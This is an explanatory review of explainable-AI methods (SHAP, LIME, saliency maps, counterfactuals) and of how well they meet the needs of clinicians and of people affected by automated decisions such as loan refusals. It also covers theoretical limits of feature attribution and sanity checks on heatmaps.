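# Do AI explanations help clinicians and the people affected by decisions?

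## The main kinds of explanation and the people they were built for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that develops methods for helping people understand why a model produced a given output. Much of the work concerns models that nobody can follow by inspection, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. A typical method explains a trained model's output for a single case with a list of scores, a coloured image, an earlier case or a sentence. Researchers built most of these methods to make models transparent in general, but clinicians who receive a prediction about a patient have a narrower need, as do the people affected by decisions that a model informs.

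A doctor in an emergency department might see a chest X-ray that a model has given a high score for pneumonia, with a heatmap colouring the lower part of one lung. The doctor has to decide whether to trust the score for this patient, and so whether to start treatment, order another test or set the prediction aside. The doctor can over-rely on the model by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that only makes the doctor more confident in the model will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

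Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and sends a letter giving four reasons: age, savings, the share of available credit in use, and the length of the credit history. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to list the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and the consumer finance regulator recommends giving up to four (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024, *Feature Responsiveness Scores*). The applicant has to decide whether to change something and apply again or dispute the refusal. Recourse is a person's ability to get a better outcome from a model by changing things they can change, so an applicant seeking it needs to know which changes would lead to an approval. Contesting is challenging a decision as wrong or unjustified, for instance because the bank held a false income figure or relied on a characteristic that discrimination law protects. To contest the refusal,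 the applicant needs to know what the bank relied on and whether it was entitled to use it.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input, such as a lab value, a pixel or an income figure, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. A positive score means the input raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it, relative to a reference such as the average output over past cases.

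LIME, one of the two best-known methods for tables of data, uses a much simpler model to approximate how the original model behaves near a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each, and fits the simpler model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original case. The simpler model's coefficients serve as the scores. Someone has to decide what counts as close, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) object in *Position*, a critique of how the field conducts its research, that the method leaves unclear what aspect of the explanation this setting is supposed to control.

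The other method is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to share a group's joint winnings among its members. In SHAP the inputs are the members and the winnings are the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. The calculation starts from the average output, as if nothing were known about the case, and then reveals the inputs one at a time, recording how far the expected output moves at each step. Because the size of each move depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Write d for the number of inputs, N for the full set of them, and v(S) for the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The score of input i is then

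$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change that input i causes when it is added to the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The attraction of the rule is a uniqueness proof, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restate in a survey of the mathematics. Shapley showed that no other rule meets four conditions together:

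- The scores add up to the whole amount to be shared.
- Two inputs that make the same difference to every combination receive the same score.
- An input that never makes a difference receives zero.
- If two games are added together, each input's scores in them add up as well.

However, the proof does not specify how to calculate v(S). Someone still has to choose how to fill in the inputs that are not yet known, and a common choice is to use values from past cases and average the results.

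### A SHAP calculation by hand

Cheon and colleagues use a lending problem small enough to work through on paper. The model has two yes-or-no inputs. It approves (output 1) only applicants under 60 with savings of at least 60,000, and refuses everyone else (output 0). There are 160 past applicants.

| Past applicants | Number | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60, savings below 60,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Under 60, savings of 60,000 or more | 40 | 1 |
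| 60 or older, savings below 60,000 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 or older, savings of 60,000 or more | 40 | 0 |

The model approves 40 of the 160, so the average output is 0.25. One refused applicant is over 60 and has low savings. If age comes first, the expected output drops from 0.25 to 0 because the model refuses everybody of that age, and savings then change nothing. If savings come first, the expected output also drops from 0.25 to 0 because the model refuses everybody with low savings, and age then changes nothing. Each factor therefore moves the output by -0.25 in one order and by 0 in the other, so each gets the average, -0.125. The two scores sum to -0.25, which is this applicant's output of 0 minus the average of 0.25, as the first of Shapley's conditions requires. Savings get the same score as age, although no amount of saving would get this applicant approved.

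A second refused applicant, over 60 but with high savings, shows why averaging over the orders matters. With age first, the expected output falls by 0.25 to 0, and savings then change nothing. With savings first, the age is still unknown and is filled in from the past applicants, 90 of 160 of whom were under 60, so the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5625. Revealing the age then lowers it to 0. Averaged over both orders, age contributes about -0.406 and savings about +0.156, which again sum to -0.25.

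The number of combinations to evaluate grows from four with two inputs to more than a million with twenty. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about twenty inputs, so working versions of SHAP take shortcuts. KernelSHAP samples some of the combinations and estimates the scores by weighted regression, while TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

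### Heatmaps

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as colours over the regions that influenced the prediction. Many heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, rely on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a quantity inside the calculation changes by a tiny amount. The colours mark a location without identifying what is there. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a mammogram on which the heatmap correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already seen, but gives no information about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

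### Cases, counterfactuals, text and readable models

Some methods explain a prediction by pointing to other cases. The simplest show the past patients or customers who most resemble the present one. A more ambitious method looks for the training cases that most influenced the prediction, by estimating how the model's error on the present case would change if a given training case had been given more weight in training. These influential cases can be very different from the present one. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an insurer that wanted to tell drivers how it priced others like them. Many of the influential cases were outliers, who affected everyone's price despite being unlike other drivers. The calculation was also too slow for serving customers.

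A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different in the input for the model to give another output. A typical one tells a refused applicant that the bank would have granted the loan had the income been 5,000 dollars higher. To find it, the software searches for the point c closest to the actual case x at which the model f gives a different answer:

$$\min_c\; d(x,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c)\neq f(x)$$

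Here d measures the distance between cases, and the designer has to choose how to define it. In the miniature lending problem, the only counterfactual for the applicant over 60 with low savings is a person under 60 with at least 60,000 saved. This is correct, but the applicant can act only on the savings part, not the age. Bhatt and colleagues also report a more practical use, at an organisation that hoped to flag errors in people's applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and explain how to correct them.

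A written rationale gives the reasons for a prediction in ordinary sentences. Lenders have long produced a simple kind by turning the highest attribution scores into stock phrases. Large language models can now write a free-text rationale for almost any prediction, including their own, but the fluency of the text is no evidence that the stated reasons produced the output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a heatmap over the inflamed part of a lung is plausible to a doctor even if the model responded to something at the edge of the film.

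The remaining option is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short scorecard, a small decision tree or a list of rules. The miniature lending model is an example, since one sentence states it completely. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe such models as ones whose logic the designer specifies openly and keeps small enough for a human to handle. They prefer these models where feasible because the model is its own explanation, so there is no question of whether the explanation is faithful. Nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of large neural networks, including language models, so methods applied after training are often the only option.

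### Who has used them

The best early evidence on actual use comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they wanted from them. The other thirty or so worked at, or advised, organisations that had experience with such tools, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops practice guidelines. Among them, feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley-based scores were its most common variety. The explanations' readers were mainly the engineers who had built the models. Of eight deployed uses listed in the study, five served engineers, three served staff who acted on the output (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators), and none served the people affected by the decisions.

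The engineers used explanations to find faults. At one company that analysed video of drivers' faces, engineers found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was using the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The mouth was a shortcut, an input that a model uses although it isn't properly relevant to the question. An odd-looking explanation like this points an engineer to something to repair but is much less useful to a customer, which was one reason interviewees gave for keeping explanations inside the organisation. They also mentioned slow computation and the risk of leaking private data. A firm that supplied explanations for credit models had risk analysts check the SHAP scores before launch, and hoped to show the scores to end users eventually but had not yet done so.

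Those interviews are now seven years old, and practice has since changed, at least in lending. Cheon and colleagues report that US companies widely use SHAP or LIME to score the inputs and list the highest-scoring ones in refusal letters, so a technique engineers had used to check models now supplies the reasons applicants receive. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 financial firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that used AI, 81% used some explanation method; general rankings of feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%) were the most common. These figures don't show whether engineers, auditors or customers read the explanations.

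Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used explanation methods whom the explanations were for. Respondents could choose more than one audience, and 62% named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% experts in some other field, and 29% non-experts. This is a wider audience than Bhatt and colleagues found, but seven in ten respondents worked in universities, so the answers reflect what researchers intend more than what organisations deploy. Only 12% had tested their explanations in a user study, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also named evaluating explanations as a main difficulty. The research literature shows a similar lack of user testing. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three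 leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 77% claimed a new method as their main contribution and about 11% claimed a study with human users.

Companies may be moving toward more contact with users. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems commercially, covering fairness, privacy and safety as well as explanation. It found that companies had begun to involve end users and domain experts, often with friction.

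Much of the published work for clinicians consists of researchers' designs, which are weak evidence of what hospitals use. For *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers in human-computer interaction and related fields and kept 43 that proposed an interface for health professionals and gave reasons for its design. Twenty-nine concerned clinical diagnosis. The reasons for some of the recurring designs mainly reflected the designers' point of view rather than the users', so Sheng and colleagues then interviewed 12 health professionals about those designs.

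## What clinicians and affected people ask of an explanation

Designers who rely on their own idea of what users want can explain things that nobody needed to know. To avoid this, researchers interview users, watch them at work or bring them into the design team. These methods produce evidence about needs, but the fact that users ask for something does not prove that it would improve anyone's decisions.

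### How researchers find out what people need

Interviews are quick and let a researcher ask why someone wants a piece of information. But if the tool does not exist yet, people have to imagine using it, and they are unlikely to ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen. They may also ask for something that makes them more comfortable with a prediction without helping them notice when it is wrong.

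Watching people work shows where and when they make decisions, which they may not think to mention when asked what they want from a tool. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, designed a tool for decisions about implanting a VAD, a mechanical pump that supports a failing heart. Clinicians made almost none of these decisions in front of a computer, so the designers had the tool generate slides for the meeting where the team decides, with the patient's predicted outcome in a corner. But observation only shows what people do with the tools they have, and it often leaves their reasons unclear.

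In co-design, users help make what they will use. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describe how engineers, designers and doctors at Google jointly wrote training materials for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. They point out that users cannot realistically try a model before it exists, but its builders need to know the users' requirements before they build it. Co-design also involves few people, who come to know the system much better than an ordinary user will.

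### What clinicians ask about a prediction

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were senior and half were in training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and centred on a hypothetical alert. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who seemed generally well but whose score was in a high-risk category.

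The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which of the patient's data had most influenced the prediction so they could compare the prediction with their own judgement, especially when the two differed. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was. Some suggested reporting only predictions with very high certainty, because they already received too many alarms. In intensive care, they wanted to see the change in the patient's condition that had led to the alert, which a list of current values does not show.

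The clinicians also needed the explanation to help them decide what to do next. For example, highlighting age as an influential input is useless if the clinician would take the same steps at any age. They did not find it useful to see similar past patients when time was short, but they thought such cases could help with a diagnosis. Some wanted to know how doctors had treated those patients and how the patients had fared.

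The clinicians already knew about machine-learning tools, and the interviewers suggested several types of explanation to them, asking for instance whether a list of the top measurements would be useful. Agreeing with such a suggestion is weak evidence of a need. The refusals are more informative, since the clinicians did not want to be shown similar patients during urgent work even though the interviewers had raised the idea. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) still draws on these ten interviews for its list of what developers should build before a clinical evaluation. It adds that models combining several sources, such as doctors' notes and vital signs, should show how much each source contributed to the prediction.

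In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants at a Danish online clinic used a working model instead of imagining one. The model predicted which of four treatments (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia) suited a person from questionnaire answers and a few personal details. The psychologists thought aloud while they tried it on four invented patients.

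The screen listed the factors for and against each prediction. Above the list was a violin plot, a shape whose position showed the probability of a treatment and whose spread showed the uncertainty. The software calculated the spread by running the model 100 times with random parts of the network switched off. The researchers defined "confidence" and "uncertainty" at the start, but the psychologists still mixed up the two words. They could read the plots, however, and referred to them more than to anything else. The list of factors helped with a patient who feared heights and bridges. His total scores were all low, but the list highlighted an answer about phobia that several psychologists had overlooked.

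The five psychologists complained mainly about information the model did not have. All five saw the lack of applicants' free-text answers as a significant limitation, because an application whose scores clearly suggest depression can turn out to be unsuitable once somebody reads the text. They also wanted to be sure that the prediction took suicide risk into account. A ranking of the inputs cannot make up for missing information, because it covers only what the model received. When personal details appeared among the factors, the psychologists wanted to know why those details mattered, and a correlation did not satisfy them.

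The psychologists' trust in the model grew with use, but partly for a poor reason. One trusted it more "because I agree with it", then added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Kelly and colleagues had trained the model on the treatments the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for past patients, so the model was likely to agree with them, and that agreement is not independent evidence that either was right. On patients held back from training, the model's balanced accuracy (the share of correct predictions, averaged over the four treatments) was 0.79, so it was wrong about one time in five. The participants did not have validation results when they said how far they would trust it, but they asked for such evidence. They said the model might send clear cases on to an interview but should never turn anyone away.

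### What clinicians ask about the model

Clinicians want to know about a model in general, not only why it made a particular prediction. *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter, Wilcox and others, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know at the outset what the model's known strengths and limitations were and what its designers had optimised it to do. They also asked about its medical point of view, meaning whose diagnoses had served as the correct answers in training and whether it tended to grade cancers as more or less severe. They compared all this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

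Cai and colleagues tried to supply these facts in the training materials but found that some did not exist yet. Pathologists wanted to know how the model performed on difficult samples, such as crushed tissue, but the people who labelled the data had recorded only the grade of the cancer. Different engineers knew of different odd errors, such as the model marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, a mistake no pathologist would make. The pathologists also objected more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms, which they could catch on review, so the engineers adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours.

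Standard performance figures did not satisfy the request for strengths and weaknesses, because pathologists did not know their own error rates on the same types of case and so could not work out when the model was more likely to be right than they were. They found one piece of practical advice most useful. If they were unsure whether a cancer belonged in the mildest grade group or the next one up, and the assistant chose the mildest, they should consider its suggestion carefully, because pathologists tend to overgrade such cases.

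Of the 17 pathologists who completed a survey after using the assistant, nine mentioned this advice. Those nine graded 78% of cases correctly with the assistant, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups scored 71% and 69%. Cai and colleagues made the comparison after the fact and do not claim that the advice caused the difference. The pathologists who remembered it may have paid more attention to the assistant.

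The clinicians in Toronto did not expect a perfect model either, and would accept one that performed poorly on some patients if it was clear why. Sheng and colleagues found that interfaces for clinicians also need evidence from outside the model, such as published studies, because doctors learn to judge a claim by the research behind it.

### Sorting needs by question, knowledge and goal

Designers can use these findings more easily when they are phrased as questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treat every explanation as an answer to a question and choose the method to suit the question. They identified the questions that each available method could help a person answer, then added questions about training data, output and performance. This gave nine categories of questions, shown here with examples for an applicant who was refused a loan.

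| Category | What the applicant might ask | What could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model assess applications in general? | An overall ranking of inputs, a set of rules or a simplified decision tree |
| Why | Why did it refuse mine? | Feature attribution, or the rule that covers this case |
| Why not | Why did it not approve mine? | A counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What would it predict if I had more savings? | A plot of the output as one input changes |
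| How to be that | What would have to be different for an approval? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | Which changes would still leave me refused? | A rule that guarantees the same result |
| Input | What data did the developers train it on? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What does the score mean, and how does the bank use it? | A description of the output and its use |
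| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures and known limitations |

Liao and colleagues put the question categories on cards and asked 20 designers and other product staff at IBM which ones their users raised. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be generally useful. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean.

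The designers often ranked questions about a single prediction highest. Users mostly asked these after a surprising result, when they wanted to know why the result they expected had not appeared. The available methods were better at explaining why a result had appeared than why another had not. One person who worked on a sales tool complained that LIME could attribute a prediction of poor sales to a boot cut but could not show whether a skinny cut would have changed the prediction.

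Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, but the designers agreed that users need to know a system's limitations. They mainly doubted that accuracy figures would convey them, so their view is closer to the pathologists' than the ranking suggests. Counterfactual questions also ranked low, and the designers could recall only three from users. Few commercial products offered counterfactuals at the time, and the designers saw uses for them once the interviewers raised the idea, so low demand for a type of explanation may mean only that people have not seen it.

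The ranking is second-hand because it comes from one company's designers speaking for their users. The categories began with existing methods, so they have the same gaps. None of the nine covers whether the bank's record of the applicant is correct, who is responsible for the decision or how to appeal. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later built a full design process on the same idea in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, with users' questions guiding the choice of method, the design and the evaluation. They tried it on a tool for predicting adverse events in healthcare.

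People with the same job title can ask different questions, so *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) describes users by what they know and what they want to achieve, instead of by labels such as "doctor" or "developer". The first part covers a person's knowledge and the context it belongs to. A psychologist may know a great deal about depression and nothing about neural networks, and an applicant knows more about their own finances than the bank does. The second part breaks a long-term goal into shorter-term objectives and specific tasks. A refused applicant's goal might be to get a fair decision, the objective to find out whether the refusal was based on a mistake, and the task to compare the income figure the bank used with a payslip. A feature attribution helps with that task only if it comes with the bank's income figure.

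### What affected people need to know

None of the studies above interviewed patients, loan applicants or benefit claimants about decisions made about them. Sheng and colleagues deliberately excluded patient-facing systems from their review because the design aims differ so much. The Danish psychologists spoke up for their applicants, and one objected to putting someone through an hour's interview only to reject them for a reason already stated in the application. But professionals are no better a source on what the people they serve need than designers are on what users need. The following five questions are based on what a person can do after an unfavourable decision, and only research with the people affected could show which questions matter most.

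**Was my data right?** Suppose a benefits office stops someone's payments because a model has flagged undeclared earnings. The claimant needs to see the earnings figure and where it came from. Knowing that earnings were the most influential factor wouldn't tell them whether the office had confused them with somebody else. Data can also be accurate but incomplete, as the psychologists found when they had questionnaire scores without the applicant's own words.

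Whether the rule was fair depends on how the model treats other people, so an explanation of a single case is rarely enough. In the miniature lending problem, the first applicant cannot tell from the equal scores for age and savings that the model refuses everyone over 60. To object, the applicant needs either the rule itself or results for different age groups, along with the lender's reason for using age.

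**What can I change?** An answer has to list changes that this person can make and that would be enough to get a different result. It also assumes that the data was correct and the rule was fair. If a bank refused an applicant because of a false income figure, the applicant should get the figure corrected rather than spend a year building up savings.

**Who is responsible?** People chose the model and set the score below which the bank refuses applicants, and someone may have the power to overturn the result. No calculation on the model's inputs will identify these people. In a hospital, the responsible person may be the treating clinician, which helps explain why the clinicians in Toronto wanted explanations they could use to justify their decisions to patients.

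**How do I appeal?** The person needs to know where to send an objection, the deadline, what evidence would count and whether a human will review the objection. The answers depend partly on the law and not at all on how the model works.

Interviews with affected people would have the same weakness as interviews with clinicians. A refused applicant might ask for the full formula but be unable to use it. Following people through real appeals and second applications would be more informative, because it would show which information led to a corrected record or a different decision.

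### Needs and the explanations people usually get

The table sets each need beside the explanation a clinician or affected person would typically receive.

| Need | Explanation usually supplied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians, about this prediction** | | |
| Which patient data drove it? | Feature attribution or heatmap | Changes over time, relevant information the model never had, and a medical reason why a factor matters |
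| How certain is it? | A single probability | How far that probability might vary, and when to disregard it |
| What should I do next? | Usually nothing beyond the score | A link to a test, a check or a treatment |
| **Clinicians, about the model** | | |
| Whom did the developers test it on, and where does it fail? | An overall accuracy figure | Results for particular patient groups and difficult cases, compared with clinicians' own results |
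| Whose judgement did it learn from, and what is it for? | Technical documentation, if any | Who labelled the training data, and how the designers weighed missed cases against false alarms |
| **Affected people** | | |
| Was my data right? | The names of the highest-scoring inputs | The values on record, their source and a way to correct them |
| Was the rule fair? | Scores for the person's own case | The rule, its effect on other groups and the reason for using it |
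| What can I change? | The highest-scoring inputs, or sometimes a counterfactual | Whether the person can make the change and whether it would be enough |
| Who is responsible? | Nothing from the explanation method | A named person or office with the power to alter the decision |
| How do I appeal? | Nothing from the explanation method | The procedure, the deadline and the evidence that would count |

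## What an attribution can and cannot say about a model

An explanation can answer a user's question only if it would look different were the answer different. Developers can check this before they recruit any clinicians or applicants, by writing down the question and comparing the explanations that each answer would produce. Many users want to know how the prediction would change if an input changed. A clinician may ask whether the predicted risk would go up if a lab value rose further, and a refused applicant whether a higher income would help. Someone checking a model for shortcuts wants to know whether the prediction would change if a marker disappeared from the X-ray. The most widely used attribution methods can produce identical scores for models for which the answers to these questions are opposite.

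### Four models and one blood test

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a complication from a single blood measurement. The patient's value is 4, and the attribution compares it with a reference value of 1. The table gives the outputs of four possible models. Each output changes linearly between the values shown.

| Model | Output at 1 (reference) | Output at 3 | Output at 4 (patient) | Output at 5 | Attribution |
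|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

When a model has only one input, SHAP assigns that input the whole difference between the patient's output and the reference output. The measurement scores 0.3 in models A, B and C, but a small further rise increases the predicted risk in A, reduces it in B and has no effect in C. Model D behaves exactly like model A when the measurement is between 3 and 5, yet the measurement scores 0 in D, which a clinician could easily take to mean that it doesn't matter.

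Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, arrives at the same scores by another route. It starts at a reference case x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual case x, adding up the slope of the output along the way:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

With one input, the small rises and falls add up to the total change. In model B the output rises by 0.4 and then falls by 0.1, so the total is again 0.3. The clinician needs to know about the fall, but the total doesn't show it.

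### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. The score a method gives feature j for model f's prediction on case x is φ_j(f, μ, x), where the baseline μ is the collection of cases used for comparison. SHAP usually uses the training data as its baseline, and Integrated Gradients often uses a single case, such as an all-black image.

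A method is complete if it meets the first of Shapley's conditions, so that its scores add up to the whole gap from the baseline average:

$$\sum_j\phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Linearity concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). A method is linear if each feature in such a model gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model:

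$$\phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j)$$

Here μ_j is the baseline for feature j alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For a model of this additive kind, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This formula uses the value of f_j at the patient's own measurement and the average of f_j over the baseline. It does not use the slope of f_j near that measurement.

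The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around the patient's value, and at least one training case in the baseline lies outside that interval. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to take whatever shape the user is asking about inside the interval and to continue in straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

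The proof builds two models that a user cannot tell apart. Take a model that rises throughout the interval, and bend it outside the interval until its baseline average produces a score of, say, 0.3. Then take a model that falls throughout the interval and bend it in the same way until its score is also 0.3. Now imagine a user who, on seeing 0.3, answers "falling" with probability h. This user is right about the falling model with probability h and right about the rising model with probability 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without looking at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues write the result as

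$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

In this example, sensitivity is the user's lowest chance of answering correctly across all falling models, and specificity is the lowest chance across all rising models.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee that SHAP won't mislead people, but it doesn't show how often SHAP does so with the models that hospitals and banks use. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, because SHAP does meet the theorem's two requirements. The theorem shows that meeting them does not give users the information they want.

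Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, using very simple models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They give a medical example of misreading such scores. Researchers studying who should be eligible for cancer trials had taken Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result, which does not follow, as Model D shows.

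### Experiments on trained networks

Networks trained on real data might not have the problems of those in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data (wine origins, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in bacteria and the age of shellfish) and three were sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They sampled 20 test cases from each dataset. To find the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed.

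They then tried to recover those answers from the attribution scores in two tasks. For recourse, they took a high positive score to mean that raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. For shortcut detection, they took a large score of either sign to mean that the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case (plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues report these results as curves without summary scores, so it is hard to say exactly how close the methods were to guessing.

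None of the datasets was clinical, though the credit data resembles the loan applicant's situation. The image experiments were a harsh test because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a doctor reads a heatmap by region. The results on tabular data are more troubling for refusal letters and risk scores, because simpler methods beat SHAP, the usual choice for explaining them.

### When attributions work, and asking the model directly

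For a linear model, every standard attribution method recovers the model's behaviour, because the slope is the same everywhere. Even then, a user has to know the baseline to interpret a SHAP score. If the output rises by w for each unit of a feature, the score is w times the feature's distance from its average. An applicant with a below-average income would therefore get a negative score for income, even though earning more would help.

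The gradient reliably predicts how a model's output responds to a small enough change in an input, because it measures the slope at the case itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can get even these small changes wrong, because their scores depend on baseline cases far away. But clinicians and applicants rarely care about tiny changes. An applicant wants to know what effect another $5,000 of income would have, and the slope at their current income may not hold over that range.

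Bilodeau and colleagues recommend putting the user's question to the model directly. In the blood test example, a developer could run the model at 3 and 5 and see at once whether the output rises or falls. To find out whether a feature matters anywhere within a range, the developer can run the model at n randomly chosen values and look for a change. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect. The probability of detecting an effect that exists is

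$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in output that counts, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. The fraction is the chance that one random value reveals the effect. If it is 5%, then 45 runs will find the effect about 90% of the time.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would give better than 90% sensitivity in one typical setting. That takes little compute for a small risk model but a lot for a large one. Responsiveness scores, which measure how many feasible changes to a feature would reverse a refusal, apply the same idea to recourse.

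Querying a model directly with a changed input shows only how its output would change. Running it with a lower lab value, for example, does not show what would happen to the patient if a drug lowered that value, because the model may have learned only a correlation. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about attribution scores, which describe causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

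The altered inputs also have to resemble real cases. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs too, and for images they often cover parts with black squares, which were not in the model's training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a model correctly labelled as containing a tumour. When irrelevant parts of the scan were covered, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, covering parts of the image pushed predictions towards "healthy", so scores calculated from such predictions partly measure the effect of the black squares themselves.

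Sridhar and colleagues propose a repair that needs little computation: it adjusts the model's outputs on covered inputs to match its predictions on the complete ones. On the brain scans it improved both LIME and SHAP, in that the features they ranked highest better preserved the original prediction on their own. But the adjustment pushes the output towards the original prediction even when a square covers the tumour, so it could also hide a real loss of evidence. The problem in the theorem also remains, because SHAP scores for the adjusted model still add up to a gap from the baseline.

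### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

A heatmap should change if the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the image. Once every weight was random, a heatmap that still looked the same could not have been showing what the network had learned.

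Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomized, as they should. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. This method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shapes in the image remain visible regardless of what the model has learned. An edge detector, which uses no model at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

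Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that looked the same for real and random diagnoses could not show how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had learned from shuffled labels.

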